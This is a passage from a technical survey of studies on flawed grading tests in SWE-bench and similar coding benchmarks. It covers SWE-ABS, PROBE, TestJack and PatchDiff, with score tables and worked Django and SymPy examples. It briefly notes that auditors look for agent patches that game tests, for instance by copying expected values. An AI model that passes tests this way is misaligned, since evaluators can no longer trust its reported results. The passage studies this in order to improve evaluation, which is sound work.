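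Yu and colleagues also found errors in the parser that reads the test logs. In one Django task, the log split a single test's entry over two lines, and the parser recorded part of the test's description, "Regression for #9362", as a test name. In another, it garbled 55 names. Fixing the parser changed the lists of grading tests for 164 of the 300 Lite tasks and 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Few grades changed, but 64 Lite patches and 79 Verified patches that had passed now failed.

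The new tests exposed weak test suites in 36 tasks (23 in Lite and 26 in Verified, with 13 in both). They rejected 170 of the 599 Lite patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of the 584 Verified patches. Correcting how the parser read test logs raised the count of wrongly accepted patches found to 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified, or 345 in all, and accounted for nearly half of the Verified total.

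After the corrections, 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on the Verified leaderboard (24.4%) changed rank. Each entry is one agent's whole set of results. The share of tasks in which the new tests found weak suites was smaller, at 7.7% for Lite and 5.2% for Verified. Neighbouring entries are often so close that a small correction changes their ranks. On Verified, Amazon's agent led with 55.0% and devlo followed with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of Amazon's accepted patches and three of devlo's, which left both at 53.6%.

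The method needs at least one accepted patch to compare with the reference, so it cannot examine tasks that no agent has passed. At the time, this excluded about a quarter of Lite and a fifth of Verified.

### SWE-ABS: looking for wrong patches that would pass

A year later, a team with the same lead author, Boxi Yu, reported a much larger effect in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes two weaknesses in tests taken from pull requests. A coverage gap is code affected by the patch that no test runs. A semantic blind spot is code that the tests run without checking everything it has to get right.

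Their first stage addresses coverage gaps. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and can run commands in the repository. It writes a broader set of tests, runs them on the developers' version and corrects them until they pass. It then reviews its tests for requirements that only the developers' patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message or an order that the issue doesn't specify, and loosens them. In a task from astropy, an astronomy library, it replaced a test for one full error message with a check that the message contains a few key words and the names of the columns concerned.

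Next, a tool slices the program around the change by following values and conditions from the changed lines, backwards to the code they depend on and forwards to the code that depends on them. It stays within the function or class that the patch edits, because searching an entire repository this way would take too much computation. The tool then measures which lines of the slice the new tests run, and GPT-5 writes further tests for the lines those tests miss.

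The second stage uses a form of mutation testing to find blind spots. GPT-5 writes up to two alternative patches per task, each meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. In one astropy task, for example, the program must accept commands in a certain file format regardless of capitalisation, including the word "NO", which marks missing data. The reference patch accepts any capitalisation, but one mutant accepts "NO" and "no" and rejects "No". The mutant passes because the developers' tests try only "NO" and "no".

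Such mutants are useful only if they are wrong, and GPT-5's patches did not always match its descriptions. In a matplotlib task, its description mentioned a subtle change in how the program draws grid lines, but its patch differed from the developers' reference patch only by a missing comment. Three language models therefore vote on whether each mutant concerns the behaviour in the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch. In a sample of 100 mutants, the vote on equivalence agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

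If a mutant that was voted non-equivalent passes the current tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant that was voted equivalent fails, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them. The second stage can thus remove false rejections as well as false acceptances, at least of the kinds the mutants represent.

### A password that is not text

The leading example in *SWE-ABS* is the Django task django-10973. The issue asks for a change in how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line program. Django should use Python's `subprocess.run` and hand over the database password in an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another. The developers wrote:

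`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

The call to `str` turns the password into text, which is necessary because `subprocess.run` accepts only text in environment variables. Agents wrote 25 patches that leave the conversion out:

`env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`

The developers' test supplies the password `'secret'` and checks that the variable contains `'secret'`. The developers' version and the 25 patches both pass, since the password is already text. The test runs the line in question, so a coverage tool would not flag it as untested. The added test supplies the number 123456. The developers' version converts it to text and passes, while the 25 patches leave it as a number and fail.

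These patches are less clearly wrong than the result suggests. According to the paper's summary, the issue is a request for a new way to pass the password, with no mention of passwords stored as numbers. A careful programmer would probably add the conversion, which would help users with numeric passwords. But a reviewer could reasonably argue that a password should be text to begin with.

### Half the tasks, a fifth of the patches

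Yu and colleagues regraded the 30 highest entries on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. In 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), at least one previously accepted patch failed. The paper calls these tasks "strengthened".

The leading entry, ByteDance's TRAE agent with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The average fall was 14.56 points, but individual falls ranged from 10.6 to 18.4, and all 30 entries changed rank. The agent Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. This pattern is expected if agents differ in how often their wrong patches pass.

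Benchmarks harder than Verified can also have weak tests. SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the best agent then scored 45.89% on it. In a sample of 150 of its tasks, the method strengthened the tests for 97 (64.7%) and lowered scores by 16.46 points on average. The sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the 500 Verified tasks include some that none had, so the 64.7% is not strictly comparable with the rate for Verified.

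To see what the rejected patches got wrong, two authors sorted 100 of them by type of error:

| Type of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong data type | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary case | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

One of the logic errors concerns the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a new record, so it should appear for users who may add records, but Django instead checked for permission to change them. The developers replaced the change permission with the add permission, while the agent's patch required both. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

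One boundary error occurred in Sphinx, which must print the Python expression `A[()]` unchanged. One agent's code removed the inner parentheses, which is correct for `A[1, 2]` but turns `A[()]` into the invalid Python `A[]`.

The boundaries between the categories are blurred. In slides for the ICML conference, Yu and colleagues classify 46% of the errors as logic errors, 29% as incomplete fixes, 13% as type errors and 12% as boundary errors, but the people who sorted them agreed only moderately. In both versions, most are logic errors or incomplete fixes, which fits the earlier guess that modern agents tend to find the right place and fix most of the problem.

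### PROBE: three conditions for a new test

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool called PROBE, first posted as STING. It also starts from altered versions of the reference patch. Some come from 32 mechanical rules, such as reversing a condition or skipping a loop, and others from GPT-5-mini, which tries ten variants per task. After the researchers filtered out variants that seemed equivalent to the original, at least one remaining variant passed the developers' tests in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). This figure measures how many test suites would accept some wrong patch, not how often agents write one.

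Li and colleagues read the tests for a sample of 77 of these tasks to see why the variants had passed:

- In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs.
- In 15, they did not run every path that the patch had changed.
- In 13, they checked the visible result but not a deeper property, such as the type of object returned.
- In six, they ran in too clean a setting.

The Django password task is among the last six. Its test covers only the case where no password variable exists beforehand and the command succeeds, so it misses variants that go wrong in other cases. *SWE-ABS* found a different gap in the same short test.

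For each surviving variant, GPT-5-mini writes tests that should tell it apart from the reference patch. PROBE keeps a test only if it meets three conditions:

1. It passes on the reference patch.
2. It fails on at least one surviving variant.
3. It does not depend on how the developers happened to write their code. To check this, PROBE rewrites the reference patch in ways that preserve its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and the test must pass on every version. A language model also screens the tests for checks tied to the developers' implementation.

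The third condition removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. One of these tests involves a Django function called `escape()`, which makes text safe to show on a web page. Fixing the issue changes the format of its output. A second function, `urlize()`, reads that output to find web addresses, and the developers updated both functions. TRAE's patch updates only `escape()`, the only function the developers' test checks. The new test sends text through both functions and compares the final address, so TRAE's patch fails.

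Li and colleagues regraded the ten highest-scoring entries whose patches were public. The generated tests rejected 329 previously accepted patches, lowering the entries' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Two further runs of the whole process rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the result does not depend on one particular set of generated tests.

They also ran UTBoost on the same patches, with GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-4o. It rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which PROBE had also rejected. If most of these rejections are correct, each set of tests missed most of the wrong patches the other found, and neither found close to all the wrong patches.

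### Why UTBoost strengthened 2% of tasks and SWE-ABS half

*SWE-ABS* reports that it strengthened 50.2% of Verified tasks, compared with 2% for UTBoost. The 2% represents ten tasks where UTBoost's tests rejected a patch from the 30 newer agents. UTBoost's own count was 26 tasks, based on patches from 2024. A task counts as strengthened only if the new tests catch a mistake in some agent's patch, so the figure depends on the agents as well as the tests.

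The two-stage method explains only part of the large gap that remains. Yu and colleagues also measured their method with stages removed. The tests that GPT-5 wrote at the outset, before any slicing or mutants, strengthened 190 tasks. The coverage step raised this to 198 and the mutants to 251. So about three quarters of the strengthened tasks needed neither slicing nor mutants.

What the initial tests had in their favour was a newer model, a view of the reference patch, and the chance to run each test and correct it. The model alone seems to matter a good deal. UTBoost lowered scores by 0.7 points on average in the *SWE-ABS* comparison and by 2.4 points when Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-5-mini, though on a smaller group of agents. Seven entries appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison of the scores in per cent:

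| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost with GPT-5-mini | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| TRAE, earlier version | 75.2 | 73.4 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
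| Harness AI | 74.8 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 60.4 |

The same patches lose about 2, 7 or 15 points depending on who wrote the extra tests. The agents' rankings vary less than their scores. PROBE and SWE-ABS rank six of these seven agents in the same order and differ only in where they place TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code.

The studies also differ in human review. *UTBoost* manually examined each discrepancy before blaming the original tests, which keeps the number of rejections down. Some of the extra rejections in *SWE-ABS* may be faulty patches that weaker tests missed, and others may be correct patches that stricter tests wrongly rejected.

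### TestJack: a runnable test for every alleged defect

Most of the methods so far write their tests before examining any particular agent's patch. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests can catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. Its tool instead examines accepted patches one at a time, and must support every claim that a patch is wrong with a test that anyone can rerun.

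An auditing agent, built on GPT-5.5, sets up three copies of the repository: one with the agent's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the benchmark's tests cover. It then searches the patch for unmet requirements, for code that the tests never run, and for tricks such as values copied from the expected answers. For each suspected defect it writes a test t, which has to satisfy three conditions. In the notation used earlier, with C as the agent's patch and X as the reference patch:

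- t checks something that the task description requires.
- exec(t, R∘X) = P.
- exec(t, R∘C) = F.

A second agent then judges the test against the task description, not the reference patch. If the agent finds that the test checks for something the description doesn't require, failing the test doesn't count against the patch.

Yao and colleagues used stronger tests to regrade 4,487 accepted patches from recent models on five benchmarks, and rejected 1,545 (34.4%). The overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

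| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Rejected | Share | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

Four fifths of the rejected patches come from DeepSWE, a set of long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, so the overall 34.4% is weak evidence about SWE-bench. The Verified and Pro figures come from one model, GPT-5.6, which attempted each task twice.

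A patch can pass without finishing the feature, as happened with a task from Navidrome, a music server. The task is to record every image file that belongs to an album, and its description specifies a new database column for them. The benchmark grades patches with one test, which checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6's patch finds the file but never creates the column, so the program cannot store what it found. TestJack's test sets up a temporary database and checks for the column. The repository's older tests also fail on this patch, with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark does not run them.

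In a task from Open Library, a book catalogue, the program has to report how many of a user's notes it could not move because of a conflict. The benchmark's test sets up only one conflict. GPT-5.6's patch always reports one failure, however many there are, and cancels the whole operation instead of moving the notes it can. Yao and colleagues note that the fixed number may be a misreading rather than a trick, because the example in the task description includes the phrase "one failure".

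Auditing each patch separately is expensive. A cheaper version audits up to three patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. This is efficient because agents often make the same mistake. On one DeepSWE task, nine of 42 accepted patches crashed in the same way when a program used a new kind of cookie store for a single request, which the official tests did not try. On the three benchmarks where it was tested, the cheaper version found 72.4% of the defective patches for 15.4% of the cost of auditing each patch separately. Tests written from the task alone, before looking at any patch, found 13.4%.

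### Were the rejected patches really wrong?

All of these methods use the reference patch to validate new tests, but a reference patch contains choices that the issue doesn't require, and a test can turn those choices into requirements. *SWE-ABS* describes an example from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The developers' fix shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, although the function they used allows 240 by default and the issue specifies no limit. One generated test required at most 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

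Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand for such tests and found them in 53, even after their automatic loosening. They revised or removed the bad checks before computing the main results. They report the 10.6% of tasks affected as their false-negative rate. Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of tasks with a bad added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The two shares can differ because a single bad test could reject one patch or thirty.

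A more cautious count excludes the 53 tasks. The new tests then strengthen 206 tasks and reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of those accepted. The other 501 rejections depend on tests that had to be repaired.

It is unknown how many of the 1,683 patches were correct. The study of 100 rejected patches can't answer this because it assigns every patch a type of error and has no category for correct ones. The 98% agreement on mutants shows only that the models can detect whether a mutant behaves like the reference patch, and a patch can behave differently and still do everything the issue asks. The vote on relevance is meant to exclude such differences, but the human check did not cover that vote.

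UTBoost's two reviewers had a short list of discrepancies, so they could consider each one on its merits. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed at first or how many suspicious patches they cleared, so the error remaining after their review is also unknown.

To check the rejections, two of Li and colleagues read 66 of PROBE's 329 rejected patches and judged them all invalid, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case elsewhere. This is the best evidence for a high q in any of the four studies, but the judges were assessing their own tool, and a sample of 66 with no errors or one is compatible with a true error rate of several per cent. The automatic safeguard would also miss some overly specific tests. Renaming variables in the pytest fix would leave the 42-character limit in place, so a test that required the limit would pass on every rewritten version, and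 only the language model's screening could exclude it.

TestJack addresses the problem most directly, by checking whether the task description supports each test. The paper still reports requirements that a reader could not have known. One DeepSWE task adds a flag showing whether a text window is "following the end" of its contents, but doesn't define its value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false. All 30 accepted patches set it to true, which is an equally sensible reading, and a generated test rejected all of them.

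Yao and colleagues therefore decided that when most models miss a requirement that the description only implies, the description is at fault and the patches remain accepted. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have an unclear description. The rule is practical but can err in either direction. For example, models trained in similar ways may all miss something that a person would consider obvious, and their patches would still be accepted.

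Their main results include no error rate measured against human judgement, but they do show how much the verdicts depend on the care taken over each patch. When the cheaper version ran tests from one audit on other patches, it rejected 1,863, and the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of those rejections. SWE-ABS's tests rejected 248 patches on the same three benchmarks, and the audit confirmed 50.4% of those rejections. The audit may have missed faults in some of the unconfirmed patches, so these percentages are not estimates of q, but they are a reason not to assume that q is close to 1.

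Model-written tests have also done poorly when researchers checked them against many patches. The benchmark *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs each generated test suite against a pool of patches, some labelled correct and some incorrect. According to Wu and colleagues, the best system wrote tests that went from fail to pass as required on 59.29% of tasks, but its tests classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9.21%. The labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, so some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

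For SWE-bench Verified, the results of the three most recent studies compare as follows:

| Study | Whose patches | Accepted | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | 30 highest entries, end of 2025 | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | The same | 11,041 | 1,683 | 15.2% |
| PROBE | 10 highest entries with public patches | about 3,850 | 329 | 8.5% |
| TestJack | GPT-5.6, two attempts per task | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |

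The share of accepted patches that fail the stronger tests is lower in the studies that did more to exclude requirements the task doesn't state. That may be because these studies wrongly rejected fewer correct patches, but they also regraded different agents, and PROBE added tests to fewer tasks. The lowest share is still about one accepted patch in 13, on a benchmark where agents with adjacent ranks often score less than a percentage point apart.

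## Accepted patches compared with the developers' own fix

Rejecting a patch with a stronger test both shows that the patch behaves differently from the developers' version and counts that difference against it. A second design separates finding a difference from judging it. Researchers first search for an input on which the two patched programs give different results, which they can confirm by running both. People then read the issue and decide whether the difference matters.

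In the earlier notation, an agent's patch C diverges from the reference patch X if some test s gives exec(s, R∘T∘C) ≠ exec(s, R∘T∘X). If the reference patch is correct, every incorrect patch diverges from it on some test, so a thorough enough search for such tests would find every incorrect patch. It would also flag some correct patches, because issues leave a lot of behavior unspecified. Two correct fixes can word a message differently or handle invalid input differently.

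In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) applied this design to SWE-bench Verified. They took every accepted patch from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, three agents with public code or technical reports. This gave them 877 patches, at most one per agent and task.

### Running the rest of the developers' tests

Before writing any new tests, Wang and colleagues ran every existing test file in the repository, not just those the pull request edited. They ran the files on both the agent's version and the developers' version, and looked for tests that only the agent's version failed. To exclude flaky tests, they reran these 20 times on the developers' version. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces.

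Of the 877 accepted patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the full test suite. Counting them as failures lowers the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points. In one task, Django had to go back to an older encoding for session data (what a website remembers about a visitor) when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the selected test files but failed a test of the matching decoding function elsewhere in the suite, apparently because it encoded data in a form that Django's decoder could not read.

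These 68 errors are the hardest in the study to dispute. The developers wrote the tests, their own patch passes them, and a project would normally run them before merging a patch. The agents could have run them too, since test files that the pull request did not change were already in the repository. A benchmark can catch these errors without new tests by running the full suite, as *Multi-SWE-bench* and SWE-rebench V2 do.

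### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

To find errors that the full suite misses, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that writes tests to separate two patches. For each accepted patch it does the following:

1. It skips the patch if it matches the reference patch in everything but comments.
2. It runs the existing tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target. Developers call such functions directly in their tests, so they probably have firm expectations of them.
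3. It picks up to ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains to the changed code.
4. For each target, it gives GPT-4o-mini both patches, the surrounding code and example call chains. It asks for a test file that passes on one version and fails on the other, and collects ten attempts.
5. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail on both versions, the model gets up to two rounds to repair them, using the results from the developers' version.
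6. It discards tests that reach the changed code by some route other than the target. It runs the rest 20 times on each version, and keeps a test only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other.

Under the last rule, PatchDiff also accepts tests that the reference patch fails, unlike the regrading experiments. Its output is therefore evidence that the two patches behave differently, but it doesn't show which one is correct.

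PatchDiff separated 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) from the reference.

| Agent | Accepted | Fail the full suite | Diverge in PatchDiff | Published score | Score without full-suite failures | Score without divergent patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 | 97 | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |
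| All three | 877 | 68 | 260 | | | |

Each check catches patches that the other misses. PatchDiff found 260 divergent patches, 215 of which had passed the full suite, but it missed 23 of the 68 patches that failed the suite. Those 23 also diverge from the developers' fix, which passes the tests they fail, so at least 283 patches (32%) behave differently from it.

Ordinary test generators did much worse than PatchDiff. On 133 patches that all the tools could handle in principle, PatchDiff found a difference in 56, while Pynguin and CoverUp found none. This was partly because Pynguin crashed on most of the patches and CoverUp often failed to set up what the project needed. Both tools also aim to cover code in general rather than to find where two versions behave differently.

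### An error silenced instead of fixed

The main example comes from SymPy, which refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates and checks for them like this:

`if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):`

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. For a real number that is zero, which Python treats as false. But when a user turns off evaluation in SymPy, `im(a)` stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy rejects every point, including the one with real coordinates in the user's report.

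In place of `im(a)`, the developers' version checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is known to differ from zero:

`im(a).is_zero is False`

CodeStory's patch left the faulty check as it was and skipped it whenever evaluation is off:

```
if evaluate:
    if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
```

PatchDiff's test tries to create `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit.

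| Coordinates | Evaluation | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | Error (the reported bug) | Accepted | Accepted |
| Imaginary | On | Error | Error | Error |
| Imaginary | Off | Error | Accepted | Error |

The patches differ only in the last row. CodeStory's patch passed the grading tests, so they cannot have required an error there. The original code got that case right only because it rejected everything, and a developer focused on valid points being rejected had little reason to test an invalid one. Wang and colleagues class the patch as a regression, and it's hard to disagree, because the user wanted valid points accepted and nothing in the user's report suggests dropping the check for invalid ones.

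### An empty tuple

A second SymPy task shows why divergence alone doesn't condemn a patch. SymPy can write out Python code as text. In Python, a tuple (a fixed list) with one item needs a trailing comma, as in `(1,)`, because `(1)` is just the number 1. SymPy was leaving the comma out. The developers changed the closing text for every tuple from `)` to `,)`:

`left, right = "(", ",)"`

Learn-by-interact's patch adds the comma only where Python needs it, under this condition:

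`if isinstance(arg, tuple) and len(arg) == 1:`

With two or more items, the outputs differ by a comma that Python ignores. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in behavior to the empty tuple, a case that no grading test can have checked against the developers' output. The agent's code correctly writes `()`, while the developers' code, as printed in the paper, writes `(,)`, which is not valid Python.

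Here the agent's patch is the better one. A generated test that took the reference output as the right answer would reject it.

### Seventy-seven differences judged by hand

Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 divergent patches to find out how many were wrong. For each one, an author read the issue, the test results and both patches, and consulted a second author if the case was ambiguous. They counted a patch as correct if it met the requirements in the issue without introducing errors.

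| Verdict | Patches | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches are regressions, like patch B in the February example. Six fix the reported bug for only some inputs. Three add a harmful change that the issue didn't require. For example, one Django patch stopped a crash but also repeated a line, which made items appear twice in a list. Two contain plain mistakes, such as catching an error type that the code never defines.

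In this sample, agents more often did too much than too little. The difference came from something extra in the agent's patch in 21 of the 77 cases, and from something missing in only four. Extra changes caused eight of the 22 errors. In most of the other cases, both patches changed the same behaviour in different ways.

The four correct patches diverged from the developers' fixes for reasons unrelated to the issue. In two cases the developers had included an unrelated change in their patch, and in the other two the generated test used an input for which the program's behavior is unspecified.

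The uncertain group is by far the largest. In one matplotlib task from this group, saving a figure with Python's `pickle` module crashed because the figure's canvas could not be saved. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas before saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle this. The developers changed the program to look up the canvas whenever it needs it, so the canvas remains available after loading. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, and didn't say whether the canvas should survive. A maintainer might have a firm view on this, but the benchmark doesn't record it.

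### From 29.6% to 11%

Wang and colleagues estimate the number of wrong patches by assuming that 28.6% of all 260 divergent patches are incorrect, which gives about 74. Another 23 patches that PatchDiff didn't flag failed the full suite, bringing the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877 accepted patches. The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total, so by this estimate their scores are about 6.5 points too high on average. Wang and colleagues give 6.4 points in the body of the paper and 6.2 in the abstract.

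So the paper contains three different shares of the accepted patches:

- 7.8% failed the developers' full test suite.
- 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch in PatchDiff's tests.
- About 11% were certainly incorrect, by extrapolation from the sample.

The last figure is the least certain. The 28.6% comes from only 77 patches, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, which puts the 11% between 8% and 14%. The 11% also depends on counting all 51 uncertain patches as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31% and the scores would be 18 points too high. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the study offers no way to tell where. In their audit, Wu and colleagues cite only the raw counts, because the extrapolation depends on assumptions about the sample.

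Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches in the sample had failed the full test suite. Of the 66 sampled patches that had passed it, only 11, or one in six, were certainly wrong, so a divergence that only a generated test can reveal is fairly weak evidence of an error.

Later papers have blurred these distinctions. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, correctly describes the 29.6% as "behaviorally divergent" from the reference, but lists it beside counts of wrongly passed patches as evidence of how often tests accept bad fixes. The original study doesn't support that use, since it found only 22 of the 77 divergent patches it inspected to be certainly wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that manual inspection confirmed 28.6% of the divergent patches as incorrect, which sounds as if all 260 were inspected. The original study's abstract can be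 read the same way because it doesn't mention the sample.

### SWE-Bench+: 251 patches read by eye

An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), relied on reading alone to assess patches from SWE-agent, an open-source agent, running on GPT-4. The official results listed 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks as resolved, and 251 of those had logs showing that every test passed. Three authors independently compared each of these 251 patches with the reference patch and the issue, then settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

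| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.67% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changes in different files or functions | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but unlike the reference patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference patch | 15 | 5.98% |

Aleithan and colleagues blame weak tests for the three groups in the middle, which contain 78 patches (31.08%). The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) misreports that percentage as the share of test cases that were too broad.

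The paper's main result is that the resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, but the 12.47% counts all 286 patches and the 3.97% counts only the 91 correct ones among the 251. If both rates are based on the 251, the fall is from 10.9% to 4.0%. Removing only the patches that weak tests let through would leave a rate of 7.5%.

The 31.08% figure should be treated with some caution, because nobody ran a test to show that the patches misbehave. The paper's example of an incorrect fix is doubtful. The Django task was to let programs go through an `OrderedSet`, a collection that remembers the order of its items, in reverse. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the reference patch reverses the underlying dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only its keys, so the two give entirely different results. But in Python, going through a dictionary in reverse means going through its keys in reverse,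 and this collection stores its items as keys. If the description is accurate, the agent's patch was probably fine, and running both versions on a set of three items would have settled the question.

Changing a different file from the one the developers changed is also only weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, where 45 were written differently from the developers' patches and some changed other parts of the code.

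The reviewers had no "uncertain" category either. On SWE-bench Verified, Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of this older agent's 112 accepted patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete, about twice the share PatchDiff reports for its three agents. The missing category may explain part of that gap, because reviewers who have to choose between right and wrong will put many unclear cases under wrong.

### When the answer is in the question

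The 82 patches with a leaked answer have a different fault. In one SymPy task, the issue contains the exact code that fixes the bug, and the agent only had to copy it. The resulting patch can be correct. Tests check what the patched program does, so they give the same result whether the agent copied the fix or worked it out. Extra tests cannot distinguish the two cases, because a test that rejected the copied patch would also reject the developers' own.

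The tests work as intended in such a case, but the score becomes a weaker measure of whether an agent can find a solution. The remedy is to edit the issue or drop the task. The count of 82 may also overstate copying somewhat, because it includes answers found only in the comments, which the models didn't see in SWE-bench's original experiments, and because the agent may not have used the answer even when it was available.

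Aleithan and colleagues then built a new set of 548 tasks from issues dated November 2023 to August 2024, and removed by hand any whose text gave a clear solution. They report that, across four systems, an average of about 68% of accepted patches did not resolve the issue. This figure deserves little weight, because the categories don't add up to the printed total for two of the four systems, and most of the suspicious patches were classed that way because they changed different files from the developers' fix. The experiment does show that removing tasks with solutions in the issue text does not fix weak tests.

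### Newer agents

Both studies looked at agents far weaker than 2026 models, but some of the faults remain because they belong to the tasks. When only the selected test files are run, any agent's patch can be accepted despite breaking tests in other files, though this may happen less often with newer agents if they run the existing tests themselves. The leaked answers also remain. Aleithan and colleagues found them behind 37 of the old agent's 112 accepted patches on Verified, or a third. The same 37 would be less than a tenth of the accepted patches for an agent that resolves 425 tasks.

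Two studies have repeated the search for divergent behaviour with recent models. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, took 331 accepted patches from mini-SWE-agent running on GPT-OSS-120B. Their tool uses Claude Opus 4.6 to predict where a patch and the developers' fix will differ and to propose an input that shows the difference. It flagged 109 patches, and running both versions confirmed a difference in 94 (28.4% of the 331). Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had a language model write tests that fail on Claude Opus 4.8's patches and pass on the reference patches. These tests lowered Opus 4.8's score on Verified from 85.0% to 58.2%. *SWE-Proof* describes the 26.8-point drop as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. The drop is 31.5% of the 425 accepted patches.

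| Study | Agents' scores on Verified | Accepted patches that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 53.0% to 62.2% | 29.6% |
| Kachroo and colleagues | 66.2% | 28.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 85.0% | 31.5% |

Divergence could have declined even though the measured rate is almost constant, because the search for differences improved along with the agents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests in the first study, and a stronger model would probably have found more differences in the same patches.

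The 28.6% can't be applied to newer agents, because neither study had people sort the differences into wrong, right and uncertain. Kachroo and colleagues state that a difference from the reference patch doesn't show that a patch violates the issue. Ma and colleagues treat each difference as evidence of an error, so their 58.2% would underestimate the share of correct patches if many of the differences are harmless. For comparison, Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of accepted patches in *SWE-ABS*.

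In *SWE-Proof*, Ma and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a structured specification in plain English, derived with the help of the reference patch. Its patches then passed the tests on 97.8% of tasks and survived the same search for differences on 80.0%, so about 18% of accepted patches diverged, down from 31.5%. This suggests that a good part of the divergence arises where the issue leaves the agent to guess what the developers wanted. However, the specification also revealed which functions to change, so clearer requirements may not account for the whole drop.

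## Expert audits of benchmark tasks and their tests

An expert audit starts from the task, whereas regrading and behavioural comparison start from patches that agents have written. Reviewers read the issue, the reference patch and the grading tests, and judge whether the tests are fair to every reasonable solution. This can uncover overly strict tests, a problem that adding more tests cannot fix. It may also reveal weak tests, depending on which tasks the reviewers choose and what question they try to answer.

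### How 1,699 tasks became SWE-bench Verified

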